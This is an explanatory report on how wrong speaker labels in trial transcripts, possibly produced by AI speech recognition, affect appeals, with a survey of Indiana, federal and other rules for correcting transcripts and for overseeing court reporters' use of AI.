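A wrong speaker label can make it look as if the defence never objected to something, or as if the judge took the prosecution's side. It can also hide a prosecutor's improper argument. The appeals court reported none of these effects in Williams's case. Even when a transcript is badly defective, courts usually try to repair it, and they order a new trial only if the defendant shows that the defect could have mattered.

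### An objection credited to the bailiff

An appeals court normally considers a complaint about a trial only if the defendant's lawyer raised it during the trial, in time for the judge to address it. Lawyers call such an objection "preserved." The lawyer generally also has to give a reason for the objection and rely on the same reason on appeal.

Indiana courts apply this rule strictly. Barry Billingsley, whose murder conviction the Court of Appeals upheld in April 2026, argued that the State had missed its deadline for trying him. The trial judge had counted some of the delay against Billingsley, and the appeals court held that he couldn't challenge that decision because he had not objected in time, according to The Indiana Lawyer (2026). A defendant without a preserved objection can still try to show "fundamental error", an error so serious that it made a fair trial impossible, but few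 succeed.

Page 177 of the Williams transcript attributes an objection to the bailiff, but readers are unlikely to take the label literally because bailiffs don't make objections. If they did, the State could have argued that the defence hadn't objected at that point and that Williams had therefore lost the right to raise the issue on appeal. The surrounding lines would also help identify the speaker. If the prosecutor was questioning a witness, the objection almost certainly came from the defence, and if the defence lawyer then argued the point under the correct name, the wrong label did no harm.

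A wrong label is more dangerous when it is believable, especially when several defendants are on trial together. New York Appellate Digest lists a case in which a defendant's objections were not preserved for appeal, partly because his lawyer had not specifically joined an objection made by "co-counsel", apparently a co-defendant's lawyer. If the transcript of such a trial swapped two defence lawyers, it could attribute one defendant's preserved objection to the other with no visible sign of the error.

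### A motion and a closing argument credited to the judge

Felix presumed that the State made the motion on pages 107 and 108. Because the transcript attributes it to the judge, the judge appears to have made the State's motion for it, and a lawyer who had only the transcript might suspect bias. A bias claim would probably fail once the State had the label corrected.

The mistake isn't always so easy to spot, because judges can do some things unasked, or "on the court's own motion". One of them is declaring a mistrial, which ends a trial before the verdict. If the defence asked for the mistrial, the State can normally try the defendant again. If the judge declared it without the defendant's consent, the constitutional ban on double jeopardy prevents a second trial unless the judge had a compelling reason to stop the first. So a defence motion for a mistrial, printed under the judge's name,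 could make a lawful retrial look unlawful. (This is only an illustration. Nothing in the footnote suggests that the motion in Williams's trial was of this kind.)

A lawyer's misstatement of the law in closing argument looks more serious on appeal if the transcript attributes it to the judge, because jurors have to follow the judge's instructions on the law but are free to reject what the lawyers tell them. Suppose a prosecutor tells the jury that the defendant must prove he didn't supply the drugs. That is wrong, since the State has the burden of proof, but a correct instruction from the judge may be enough to cure it. If the transcript labels the speaker THE COURT, the same sentence looks like a false instruction, which is far more likely to overturn a conviction. If instead the judge gave the false instruction and the transcript attributed it to the prosecutor, the mistake would hurt the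 defendant by making a grave error look minor.

Wrong labels can also hide what a prosecutor did. Prosecutors may not invite jurors to infer guilt from a defendant's silence, so lawyers preparing an appeal read closing arguments for remarks that come close. In *Ben-Yisrayl v. State* (2001), the death penalty case that Felix cites in his footnote, the prosecutor challenged the defence lawyer to explain why anyone would voluntarily confess to a crime he did not commit. The defence asked for a mistrial, but the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that jurors could not reasonably have taken the remark as a comment on the defendant's silence. If the transcript had attributed the remark to the judge, the appeal would have been about the wrong person's conduct.

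### How a party gets a transcript corrected

Indiana's procedure for correcting a wrong speaker label is in *Rule 32. Correction Or Modification Of Clerk's Record Or Transcript* (2001), part of the state's Rules of Appellate Procedure. Either side can use it for any disagreement about whether the transcript "accurately discloses what occurred" at the trial.

Williams's lawyer, for example, could have filed a motion asking the trial court to replace BAILIFF with the lawyer's own name at line 15 of page 177. The rule doesn't say what evidence counts, so the lawyer could have offered the audio, the court reporter's notes or a sworn statement. The trial judge must then issue an order that either confirms the transcript or corrects it to show what happened. If the judge corrects it, the clerk sends the appeals court a supplemental transcript whose title identifies it as corrected.

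The trial court can do this until the reply brief is due. After that, the party needs the appeals court's permission to ask. The reply brief is normally the last one, so a lawyer who notices a wrong label while writing the appeal still has time. That deadline had presumably passed by the time the appeals judges were deciding Williams's case. The quoted parts of the footnote don't mention any motion for a correction.

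If nobody asks for a correction, the judges use the transcript as it is. The Indiana Court of Appeals wrote in *Bryan D. Cowan v. State of Indiana* (2009) that it presumes the record it receives "needs no modification", and pointed to Rule 32 for cases where it does. Felix and his colleagues were a little more generous in *Williams*, because they worked out for themselves who had probably spoken.

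When part of the evidence has no transcript, *Rule 31. Statement Of Evidence When No Transcript Is Available* (2016), also in the Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure, lets a party or the party's lawyer write a sworn statement of the evidence from "the best available sources", which may include their own memories. The other side has fifteen days to respond. The trial judge holds a hearing if needed, changes anything that seems wrong, and certifies the statement, which becomes part of the record on appeal.

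Under Rule 31, if the parties disagree over what the judge said or did, and the judge refuses to certify the appellant's version, the judge must file an affidavit giving his or her own recollection. The appeals court then sees both accounts. Rule 32 has no such provision, so if a defendant claimed that the judge made the remarks labeled THE COURT, and the State claimed that the prosecutor made them, the same judge would decide who was right. That would be much less worrying if there were an audio recording.

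The Rule 31 procedure replaced a simpler one that was more favorable to defendants. The Indiana Court of Appeals explained in *Dunbar v. State* (1974) that courts used to grant a new trial if there was no transcript and the judge and parties could not agree on what the witnesses had said. Now the appellant has to try to rebuild the record, even with poor materials. In *Marriage of Graddick v. Graddick*, a woman argued that she couldn't prepare a statement because her trial lawyer didn't remember the hearing well enough. The same court replied that the rule still required her to use the best source available. In 2019 it dismissed a father's appeal in *In the Matter of the Paternity of Kierstyn Maria LaMar* because he had not supplied a sufficient record.

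A party can still lose an appeal after the record is rebuilt. In the Indiana Court of Appeals case *A.S. v. Ind. Dept. of Child Services* (2021), an equipment malfunction left most of the hearing at which a mother lost her rights to her daughter unrecorded. She challenged both the reconstructed statement and the decision on appeal, and lost on both.

### The federal version

Federal courts combine these procedures in *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal*, one of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. It would not have applied to Williams, whose trial was in a state court, but many states have similar rules. Rule 10(c) resembles Indiana's Rule 31, except that the other side has fourteen days to respond. Rule 10(e) deals with corrections, and it offers more than one route:

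- If the parties disagree about whether the record "truly discloses what occurred", the trial court settles the question and changes the record to match.
- If error or accident has left out or misstated something material, the two sides can simply agree on a correction. The trial court or the appeals court can also correct it, even after the record has gone to the appeals court.

The prosecutor and the defence would presumably agree quickly that a bailiff didn't object. The appeals court could also have corrected the label itself instead of sending the question back to the trial court.

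The rule lets a party correct the record but not add evidence that the trial court never saw, as *Tenenbaum v. Caldera* explains. Corrections don't always help the person appealing. In a case before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, a defendant argued that nobody had sworn in his jury, because the transcript showed no oath. After he filed his first brief, the trial judge certified a supplemental transcript. The court reporter had recorded the oath in stenographic notes but left it out of the transcript by mistake. If a transcript wrongly attributed the State's closing argument to the judge, a defendant who planned to appeal on that basis could expect a similar correction.

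Courts can correct a transcript without a hearing or the best evidence. In *The People v. Jamar Bethune*, a 2017 case under New York law, a judge had corrected a transcript based on a lawyer's affidavit about a conversation with the court reporter. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's top court, said an affidavit from the reporter would have been preferable but let the correction stand.

Rule 10(e) gives little guidance on how to settle a real dispute. Castro (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e)*, complains that a court can trust the certified transcript because nobody has proved it wrong, even though the defendant can't get the recording that might prove it wrong without first producing proof. John Anthony Castro is a federal prisoner with a transcript dispute of his own, so he is hardly neutral, and his letter is only a suggestion to the committee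 that oversees the rules. But the problem is real for a stenographer's backup audio. By Castro's account, federal courts generally don't treat such audio as a public record, though some have allowed access after finding a concrete reason to doubt the transcript.

He would require anyone disputing a transcript to identify the exact passage, propose a correction and explain why it matters to the appeal. In return, the court could order the reporter to keep the audio and have a neutral person compare it with the transcript, particularly if the dispute concerned the judge's words. These demands seem reasonable once someone has noticed an error, but they would not help anyone find one.

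### What the Constitution requires

The US Supreme Court has never required a perfect transcript. In *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956), it held that a state that allows appeals can't in effect deny them to defendants too poor to buy a transcript. In *Draper v. Washington* (1963), it added that instead of paying for a stenographer's transcript, the state may sometimes supply a substitute, if it gives the appeals court an "equivalent report" of the events the defendant is complaining about.

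In *Mayer v. City of Chicago* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to minor offences. Illinois supplied free transcripts only in felony cases, and a transcript of Mayer's trial would have cost about $300. The Court held that he was entitled to a record complete enough for a court to consider his claims properly, though not necessarily a full transcript.

All three defendants lacked a transcript, so their cases don't settle what happens when a state supplies a complete transcript that is partly wrong. But the standard those cases set depends on what the defendant is arguing, so the same wrong label could be harmless in one appeal and a serious defect in another.

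### When a defective transcript earns a new trial

Felix also took the phrase "far from the best" from *Ben-Yisrayl*, where it appears in the same sentence as the remark about imperfect records. In the next sentence, the court concluded that none of the errors raised a material issue. The transcript in that case was much worse than Williams's, and the defendant was on death row.

The court reporter at Obadyah Ben-Yisrayl's trial gave up transcribing her stenographic notes before she was halfway through. A second reporter took over and found many passages hard to decipher, so a specialist in rebuilding records came in from Washington State. Ben-Yisrayl's lawyers asked for a new trial because of the remaining gaps and errors. The Indiana Supreme Court refused in 1994 and ordered the trial judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyers to reconstruct the faulty passages. They were to give the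 gist of any passage whose words they couldn't remember or, if they couldn't remember the gist, say whether the passage raised any material issue. They spent nearly four days on it. The two sides could not agree on a few passages, and the judge adopted the State's version of three.

Years later Ben-Yisrayl produced a 61-page list of further errors. Some were trivial, such as "imunity", but most of the private discussions between the judge and the lawyers were missing. The Indiana Supreme Court had two law clerks read all five thousand pages. It concluded that it would be unreasonable to make Ben-Yisrayl prove he had preserved his objections in discussions that weren't recorded, and that courts should take a liberal approach to issues that might otherwise count as waived. But he still had to describe "some plausible way" in which the missing material had harmed him, and he lost after failing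 to do so. Both parts of the ruling would matter to any Indiana defendant with a mislabeled objection.

By the same reasoning, an Indiana court should not reject a defendant's complaint merely because the transcript attributes the objection to the bailiff. The defendant would still have to explain what was wrong with the evidence and why it mattered.

That last step defeats many appeals. In *Cook v. State* (2015), the Indiana Court of Appeals didn't have a full record of the defence's objection to testimony about the accuracy of a set of scales. The court decided that this made no difference because other evidence also supported the weight of the cocaine, so any error in allowing the testimony would have been harmless. A defendant whose transcript has a wrong speaker label may therefore need to show both that the label hides a mistake at the trial and that the mistake affected the outcome.

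Indiana courts sometimes find that a record is beyond repair. *Ben-Yisrayl* quotes an earlier ruling that a new trial is appropriate when there is "no usable transcript". In *Roberts v. State* (2003), the Indiana Court of Appeals distinguished a case in which reconstruction would have been a "Herculean task" from Roberts's case, in which the evidence was simple and the parties mostly agreed about it. The court upheld Roberts's conviction for resisting law enforcement.

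### Two opposite results

A jury found Joseph Meyers, the New York defendant whose stenographer typed "blah blah blah", guilty of murdering a neighbour by arson. His trial transcript was far more damaged than Williams's. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *The People v. Joseph A. Meyers* (2026), it lacked three full days of jury selection, the opening statements, the closing arguments and the verdict, and parts of the witnesses' testimony were garbled.

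A lower appeals court ordered a reconstruction hearing instead of a new trial. The hearing lasted four days, and the defence could question every witness. The trial judge, his law clerk, two court clerks, the prosecutors and Meyers's trial lawyers testified, and the judge produced 124 pages of notes he had taken during the trial.

The New York Court of Appeals upheld Meyers's conviction in May 2026. It called the transcript "utterly inexcusable" but presumed, as New York courts do, that the trial had been conducted lawfully. To overcome that presumption, Meyers had to identify an issue that he might have appealed and show that the record was too poor for a court to review it. He identified no such issue, arguing that too much of the transcript was missing for anyone to know whether there was one. The court answered that his trial lawyers would have remembered any serious issue and that it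 would probably have appeared in the trial judge's notes.

This reasoning is sensible for big events, such as a dispute over whether a witness could testify, but less convincing for a single sentence in a closing argument. A lawyer may not remember one improper remark years later, and if no one objected, the judge had little reason to write it down.

In Ohio, Bridget McGervey won a new trial after a Cleveland judge found her guilty of a much smaller charge, aggravated disorderly conduct, over a quarrel with a shopping centre security guard. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Cleveland v. McGervey* (2022), nobody turned on the recording system until 1:14 p.m., when the prosecutor was already cross-examining her, so the entire prosecution case was missing from the recording.

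Ohio courts ask whether the defendant requested a recording or objected to not having one, tried to rebuild the record, and suffered real harm from its absence. McGervey's new lawyer hadn't been at the trial, her old one couldn't recall specific testimony, and her health had impaired her own memory. The city argued that body-camera footage proved her guilt anyway, but the Ohio Court of Appeals declined to assume that the footage had been properly admitted when it couldn't see how it had been admitted.

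McGervey lost fewer days of transcript than Meyers, but she lost the part that mattered most. Meyers's missing days held no testimony, and most of what the witnesses said survived. He also had a judge with good notes and several people who remembered the trial. A North Carolina case mentioned in the ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* fits the same pattern. The court ordered a new trial after faulty equipment lost crucial parts of the victim's testimony.

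It also matters whether anyone tries to rebuild the record. In an appeal by a defendant named Weideman, the Ohio Court of Appeals (2024) had an incomplete transcript because some audio files were corrupted. The court repeated the rule that it must presume the trial was conducted properly if it has neither a complete record nor a substitute statement.

### Greenfield's objection

Scott Greenfield, the criminal defence lawyer who writes Simple Justice, thinks the Indiana court's advice to proofread misses the real problem. He writes that lawyers are supposed to check transcripts, but many don't bother and many can't remember who said what. A different lawyer often handles the appeal, and Greenfield writes that this lawyer "would have no ability to know" which parts are accurate. He asks whether the new lawyer should rely on the trial lawyer "who was just fired and replaced".

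The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar concern in *Hardy v. United States* (1964), where a new court-appointed lawyer had received only the prosecution's part of the transcript. The Court held that he needed the rest, including the defence evidence and the judge's instructions to the jury, because he could not otherwise find errors in a trial he hadn't attended. It quoted a law review article that described trial lawyers' memories and notes as often "faulty and incomplete". In a separate opinion, Justice Arthur Goldberg called interviews with the people at the trial "a poor substitute for a transcript" and said a defence lawyer shouldn't have to rely on people whose conduct may have caused the errors.

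*Hardy* rested on federal statutes, not the Constitution, so it doesn't bind Indiana. It also supports only half of Greenfield's argument, because the remedy in *Hardy* was to give the new lawyer the whole transcript. That solves the problem if the transcript is accurate, but Greenfield is asking what happens when the transcript is wrong.

The best way to check a speaker label is to listen to the audio. Indiana courts record their trials, so a new lawyer who suspects a line is mislabeled can ask to hear it or ask the trial judge to listen. But a believable wrong label probably won't arouse suspicion, and finding it would then mean playing the whole trial. The new lawyer also doesn't know the voices. It's easy to learn the voice of a prosecutor who talks for hours, but the lawyer may be unable to tell who said a single muffled word, just as the software could be.

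Even with audio, an appeals court can't always review a trial properly. In *State v. Riddlebarger* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals added the trial recording to the record and still found the record inadequate for meaningful review.

Trial lawyers are more useful than Greenfield suggests, if they are asked specific questions. McGervey's lawyer couldn't reconstruct a morning of testimony, but a lawyer can much more easily say whether they made a particular objection, especially after rereading the surrounding page. The lawyers in *Ben-Yisrayl* and *Meyers* both helped restore passages. One of Ben-Yisrayl's appeal lawyers had also been at his trial, and the court counted this against his claim that the gaps had hurt him. But a trial lawyer has a strong incentive to remember objecting if the new lawyer plans to argue that failing to object was incompetent.

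A reconstruction hearing can settle disputes only about passages that someone has already questioned. The participants in Ben-Yisrayl's hearing worked through a list of errors that his appeal lawyers had drawn up, and he later complained that the list was incomplete. The leniency that Indiana's highest court offered him has the same limit. Judges can make allowances for gaps they can see, but they have no reason to do so when a remark is credited to the wrong person on a page that reads smoothly.

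So Greenfield is right about believable errors and mostly wrong about absurd ones. His objection also isn't specific to AI, because a typist's wrong label would leave a new lawyer just as helpless. Software would make the problem worse if it produced more believable wrong labels.

Defendants could also check the transcript, though neither Greenfield nor the Indiana court mentions this. They sit through the whole trial, know their own lawyer's voice and have the most to lose. But many are in prison by the time the transcript arrives, and Castro points out that a right to inspect records at a clerk's office is of little use to someone who can't go there.

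## What do courts require of people who use AI to prepare transcripts?

In Indiana and in the federal courts, a court reporter who uses AI must certify the finished transcript, just like one who typed every word. The main transcript rules in both systems don't mention AI or require the reporter to disclose that software wrote the first draft.

### Indiana's rules and the footnote

On 1 June 2026, the Indiana Supreme Court amended Rule 28, which requires the court reporter to certify that the transcript is correct. The amended text published by Indiana Courts contains nothing about AI or speech recognition.

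Rule 11 is just as permissive. The text published by Indiana Courts lets a court reporter use "outside transcribers or transcription services" and doesn't require the reporter to name them to the parties or find out how they work. Whoever wrote that phrase was probably thinking of companies that employ typists, but it also covers companies that use speech recognition. So if someone did use AI on the Williams transcript, that alone would not have broken either rule. The failing would have been certifying an incorrect transcript as correct, and the same would be true if a typist had made the errors.

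The footnote therefore adds little to the court reporter's legal duty. In the passage Language Log quotes, Felix tells AI users to "proofread and ensure the accuracy of the generated product". A court reporter already needs to do some such check to honestly certify a transcript as correct. But Felix names a method, proofreading, which neither rule does, and he addresses everyone who uses such systems, including outside transcribers who never sign the certificate. A court reporter who files an unchecked draft after July 2026 will also find it harder to claim ignorance. However, people can proofread without listening to the recording, and the quoted text doesn't tell them to do so.

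The judges in *Williams* had to guess from the errors whether anyone had used AI, so a disclosure rule would have helped them more than another reminder about accuracy. If the certificate had named the software, the lawyers on both sides would have known what kinds of errors to look for while the transcript was still easy to correct.

Such a rule should require the court reporter to name any software that turned the recording into text or assigned the speaker labels. If it required disclosure of any "AI", it would cover the features built into ordinary word processors, and nearly every certificate would soon include the same meaningless line. Limiting the rule to "generative AI" might leave out speech recognition altogether.

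### The Indiana judiciary's AI policies

The Indiana Supreme Court adopted an AI policy in 2025 for its own staff and the staff of its administrative office. According to *Guardrails for the Future* (O'Malley, 2025), the committee that wrote the policy considered whether AI needed new ethical rules. It concluded that AI is a tool, and that the codes of conduct for judges, court employees and lawyers already regulate how people use tools. Felix's footnote relies on much the same idea.

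The policy warns staff that AI output may be inaccurate or biased. It also requires them to find out whether a vendor's software includes AI, even when the vendor is upgrading a product the court already has. The vendor discloses this to the court, but the parties to a case are not told. The policy does not cover trial court reporters, who work for their counties.

Courts can easily start using AI through a contract they already have. The Indiana Court Times reported that when the organisers of the Marion County mental health pilot looked for a way to speed up transcripts, they learned that The Record Exchange, a vendor already in use, could convert speech to text.

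For trial courts, the same committee produced a toolkit of model policies, which the Indiana Supreme Court approved and circulated by February 2026. Each court may "adopt, reject, or modify" them, according to *From Guardrails to Toolkit* (O'Malley, 2026). The committee chose this approach because county courts differ. Some have a large county IT department that can test products, while others hire a contractor. The toolkit includes a card of basic rules and questions for vendors, a checklist for writing a policy, model terms and a buyer's guide. It discourages judges from banning AI outright, because programs such as Microsoft Office already contain it.

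O'Malley's article says much more about protecting data than about checking output. The model terms distinguish between open, closed, and "closed-and-sequestered" models, and the buyer's guide advises judges not to rely on a vendor's word about security. These precautions matter because a trial recording can include testimony that the public isn't allowed to see. Rule 28 requires the court reporter to mark such passages when a party has asked to exclude them. But a secure program can still attribute an objection to the wrong person, such as the bailiff, and the article doesn't mention transcripts or speaker labels.

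It is unknown whether the trial court in Williams's case had adopted an AI policy. Such a policy could have required disclosure or a check against the audio, even though the state's rules did not.

### The federal courts

Federal law on transcripts is older and gives the certificate more explicit force. Under 28 U.S.C. § 753(b), the court reporter, or another person the court designates, transcribes the original record and attaches an official certificate. Courts must treat the certified transcript as "prima facie" correct, meaning it stands unless someone shows it is wrong. Only transcripts made from certified records are official.

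A program's raw output therefore has no official standing in a federal court, but once an authorised person certifies the text, the court presumes it is correct. This presumption doesn't depend on how carefully that person checked the text. If a certified transcript attributed a prosecutor's remark to the judge, the party who noticed would have to show that the label was wrong.

The statute requires the reporter to certify the original notes or recording and file them with the clerk, who must keep them for at least ten years, according to the text on FindLaw. A transcript can therefore be checked against the original. vLex's *Certificate of Official Court Reporter* reproduces a federal form for recordings of arraignments, pleas and sentencings. On it, the reporter declares that they have played back the recording and that it is clear enough to transcribe "without undue difficulty". The form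 covers the audio and not any transcript, but it does require the reporter to say what they did. Indiana's certificate requires only a statement that the transcript is correct.

According to U.S. Courts' *Court Reporting Guidance*, the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, sets detailed requirements, and each court runs its own reporting service within them. The overview chapter of U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy, Vol. 6* (2022), which covers court reporting and electronic sound recording, dates from the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

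Some stenographers give lawyers live, unedited text during a trial. An older rule in U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy, Vol. 6, Ch. 5* says that this text should carry no certification, and that the disk it comes on may be stamped "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only". Courts could treat speech recognition drafts the same way, so that lawyers who receive them know that nobody has vouched for their accuracy.

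A U.S. Senate bill, the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would create a task force to review how American courts use AI speech-to-text and recommend changes. The federal judiciary would have to set up the task force, which would have 15 members, according to FedScoop (2026). The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) backs the bill, and *Posts tagged as "AI"*, a news page of its magazine, The JCR, lists Senators Roger Wicker and Peter Welch and Representative Harriet Hageman among the sponsors. The bill would place no duties on court reporters. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

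### Rules that are still drafts or plans

Binding rules written specifically for machine-made transcripts are hard to find. The Minnesota Legislature's *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records*, a draft bill from January 2026, would require human oversight when anyone creates an official court record, but as a draft it is not binding. Its definition of an AI tool includes machine learning, large language models and anything similar that people use to "generate, analyze, or transcribe" audio, so a court reporter could not avoid the rule by arguing that a speech recogniser isn't generative AI.

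In England and Wales, a member of Parliament asked justice minister Sackman whether AI transcripts would have the same status as human ones in appeals. She did not say yes or no, but answered in January 2026 that the courts would have to define the transcripts' "evidential status" and have people review them before using them widely. The immigration tribunal's pilot has the more modest purpose of helping judges prepare and write their decisions.

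Solicitor News reports that Sackman also promised procedures for finding errors, challenging them and correcting them, without describing any. In April she commissioned research on AI transcripts of criminal hearings, which Sir Brian Leveson had recommended in his review of the criminal courts. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, wants courts to keep the audio so that people can check the transcripts, according to New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026). Keeping the audio seems the most important of these safeguards, because anyone who challenges an error needs evidence of what people said.

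| | Must a person certify the transcript? | Must anyone disclose AI use? | Must the court keep audio? | Which version prevails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Yes | Not under Rules 11 and 28 | Courts must record all hearings and trials | The trial judge decides what happened |
| Federal courts | Yes | Not under section 753(b) | At least ten years, if the audio is the original record | The certified transcript, unless someone shows it is wrong |
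| England and Wales (plans for AI transcripts) | A person must review it; its legal status is undecided | No rule announced | The Law Society has asked for this | Undecided |

Courts can also act without waiting for a new rule. Court News Ohio describes a trial court where a staff member called Riedel uses an AI program to turn the audio of a hearing into a Word document. Her judge, Andrew Ballard, looked for the software because "waves of transcript requests" were overwhelming her. He says "nothing is certified straight from AI". His court openly uses AI but still requires a person to take responsibility, which is roughly what Felix asked for.

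The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises state judiciaries but can't impose rules on them, has also examined AI transcription. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reported in October that the centre had identified both benefits and risks. The newspaper called the technology "a promising tool" for courts that want to make transcripts easier to obtain.

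### Reporters, courts and vendors

The NCRA wants the official record to come "directly from the court reporter's and/or captioner's own work product", according to its *Policies and Procedures Manual*. Ballard's court does not meet that standard, however carefully Riedel corrects the draft, because the software wrote it. The association does accept AI as a supplement. Its board adopted guidelines on AI for stenographers, which The JCR's *NCRA COPE AI best practices and guidelines* (2026) lists with separate guidance on AI notetakers. Both are dated 17 July, six days before the *Williams* decision.

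Some of the association's best evidence is about failed recordings. Its 2023 white paper describes a family lawyer, Melissa Buchman, who lost a domestic violence case after a digital recording of a remote deposition missed 55 pages of testimony. A recorder may stop working for hours before anyone notices. The white paper also cites a statewide staffing study from Washington, which began after someone asked the Pierce County Superior Court in late 2018 whether electronic recording would save money. The study found that the savings would be minimal and that the court would suffer from losing live transcripts.

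Other evidence in the white paper has become less persuasive. The National Court Reporters Association calculates that a typist needs four hours to transcribe each hour of audio, or 28 hours for a seven-hour day in court, whereas a stenographer can deliver the same day's transcript shortly after the hearing. This is a good reason to prefer stenographers to typists, but in a court that already relies on recordings, it is an even better reason to use speech recognition, which produces a draft in minutes.

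The paper also argues that a transcript made by anyone other than the person who made the recording doesn't comply with Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. But the sentence it quotes from the rule covers only "stenographically reported testimony" and gives one way to prove that testimony at a later trial. The sentence doesn't prohibit other kinds of transcript.

At a 2026 conference in Alabama, many circuit judges wore stickers reading "No AI in my courtroom", according to The JCR's *No AI in my courtroom* (2026). The Alabama court reporters who handed them out were worried that official court reporter jobs might be eliminated.

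The strongest evidence on the other side comes from California, where a statute barred electronic recording in most civil cases even if no court reporter was available. More than a million proceedings in one year had no verbatim record, according to Community Legal Aid SoCal. People who could not afford a private reporter often had no transcript for an appeal. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero explained in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* that the affected cases included child custody disputes and domestic violence restraining orders.

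On 10 August 2026, the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that trial courts must provide low-income civil litigants with an official record, by electronic recording if necessary, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026). At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) reports that the justices relied on their common-law powers rather than the state or federal constitution, and warned the legislature not to undo the result.

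For The Record, which sells recording systems, called the ruling a landmark in *A Momentous Step for Equitable Access to Justice*. The JCR's *California Supreme Court expands electronic recording access for indigent litigants* stresses that courts may use the exception only when an indigent litigant asks for a record and no reporter is available. The JCR's narrower reading is accurate. The ruling concerns how courts record speech and doesn't establish that software can transcribe it accurately.

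Outside California, the evidence of a court reporter shortage is less specific. In a 2025 survey by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, 68% of judges and court professionals said their courts had been short of staff in the past year, and 61% expected shortages to continue. But the figures cover court staff in general, not just court reporters, and Thomson Reuters sells AI products to the legal profession.

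Indiana's own argument for using AI is mainly that transcripts take too long. Many of its court reporters told the designers of the Marion County pilot that the ordinary 45-day deadline was already hard to meet. Chief Justice Rush credited AI with reducing the time and cost of transcripts there, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State of the Judiciary*. Her court, which makes the rules for transcripts, has an interest too, because it benefits when they become cheaper.

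JAVS, a company that sells equipment for multi-channel courtroom recording, acknowledges in *How AI Is Changing Courtroom Recording and Transcription* that AI "can have difficulty attributing statements correctly", which is the most important problem in *Williams*. It adds that AI can't ask a speaker to clarify something, and it recommends human review and good multi-channel recordings.

The NCRA's argument is persuasive for courts that could still have a skilled stenographer in the room. Most Indiana trial courts gave up stenographers long ago and have people type transcripts from recordings. In those courts, a properly checked speech recognition draft could well be better than a typist's rushed transcript, and the rules should focus on the checking.

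### Penalties for court reporters

Indiana has punished a court reporter for a late transcript, but there seems to be no published case of it punishing one for an inaccurate transcript. Regina Gillum, a court reporter in the Allen Superior Court, was responsible for the transcript in the appeal of Mathew Cramer, whose case number marks it as a murder case. Cramer filed his notice of appeal on 24 January 2023. By June, Gillum had obtained a third extension, and she still had not filed the transcript when that extension ran out.

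On 11 July the Indiana Supreme Court ordered her to file the whole transcript by noon on 14 July, with an explanation. She filed neither on time. The justices then ordered her to show why they should not hold her in contempt, and she filed the transcript the next day, 18 July. She explained in an affidavit that she had been working on seven other cases in order of their due dates.

When the justices checked those dates, they found that Gillum had finished one of the seven transcripts four days before Cramer filed his notice of appeal. The appeals in the other six cases began two to five months after Cramer's transcript was originally due. In September a majority found her in contempt for willfully disobeying the court's orders, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Published Order Finding Court Reporter Regina Gillum in Contempt and Imposing Sanctions* (2023).

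Her penalty was mild. The court required her to swear to the truth of any future request for more time and warned her that further disobedience could bring a harsher penalty. In its order, the court did not fine her or criticize the transcript's accuracy.

Courts could not easily use the same power against someone who prepared a careless transcript, because Gillum's offence was disobeying direct orders. In *Williams*, the judges would first have had to order the court reporter to correct the transcript or explain how it was made, and the quoted parts of the footnote contain no such order. Knowingly signing a false certificate would be more serious, but nothing suggests that the court reporter knew about the errors.

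Indiana also doesn't license court reporters, so it has no licence to revoke. Lawyers are more exposed to penalties, and the New Mexico lawyer was fined $5,000 over testimony that ChatGPT invented. Any consequence for an Indiana court reporter would most likely come from the trial judge, who appoints the official reporter under the statute in Counsel Stack's *Appointment and duties of official reporters* (2026). A judge could reprimand or replace a reporter without publishing an order, so the absence of published penalties doesn't prove that careless reporters go unpunished.

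## What checks would catch a wrong speaker label?

A court reporter who read the Williams transcript while listening to the whole recording would probably have caught all three misattributions. A computer applying a short list of rules about who says what at a trial would probably have caught them too, in seconds. Listening takes much longer, but it can also reveal believable errors that break no rule, such as a swap between two lawyers on the same side.

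The table's judgments of each check are rough and partly guesswork, because nobody has published how the transcript was made, and there seem to be no tests of these checks on speaker labels in court transcripts.

| Check | Motion credited to the judge | Objection credited to the bailiff | Closing argument credited to the judge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A microphone for each position | Probably | Probably | If the jury box has its own | Equipment and someone to watch it |
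| Naming lawyers aloud | Probably | Probably | Probably | A second or two each time |
| A log of who speaks | Probably | Perhaps not | Yes | Someone's attention all day |
| Flags on uncertain labels | Perhaps not | Probably | Perhaps not | Listening to each flagged line |
| Rules about roles | Probably | Yes | Probably | A short program and some false alarms |
| Proofreading against the audio | Probably | Probably | Yes | At least ten hours |
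| Review by the trial lawyers | Probably | Probably | Yes | Lawyers' time |
| A transcript linked to its audio | If someone doubts the line | If someone doubts the line | If someone doubts the line | Little, once the audio has time marks |

### In the courtroom

The Lawrence County Common Pleas Court in Ohio uses AI to draft its transcripts. The court has microphones at the bench, the witness box, both counsel tables and the jury box, according to Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts*. Tina Riedel, the court reporter, can play back one microphone at a time to pick up words she would otherwise miss.

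With that layout, the microphones would show that an objection came from the defence table and a motion from the prosecution's. The jury microphone would help most with the closing argument, because a prosecutor addressing the jurors would be loudest at the jury box. In Indiana's suggested layout, the prosecutor would be loudest on a channel shared with the judge.

Microphones can't separate the voices of two lawyers at the same table, and they can fail. Riedel attends every hearing to check the microphones and watch the recording software. She also sees who is speaking, but she may not remember by the time someone requests the transcript. One recent request covered eight pre-trial hearings and a trial spread over four years.

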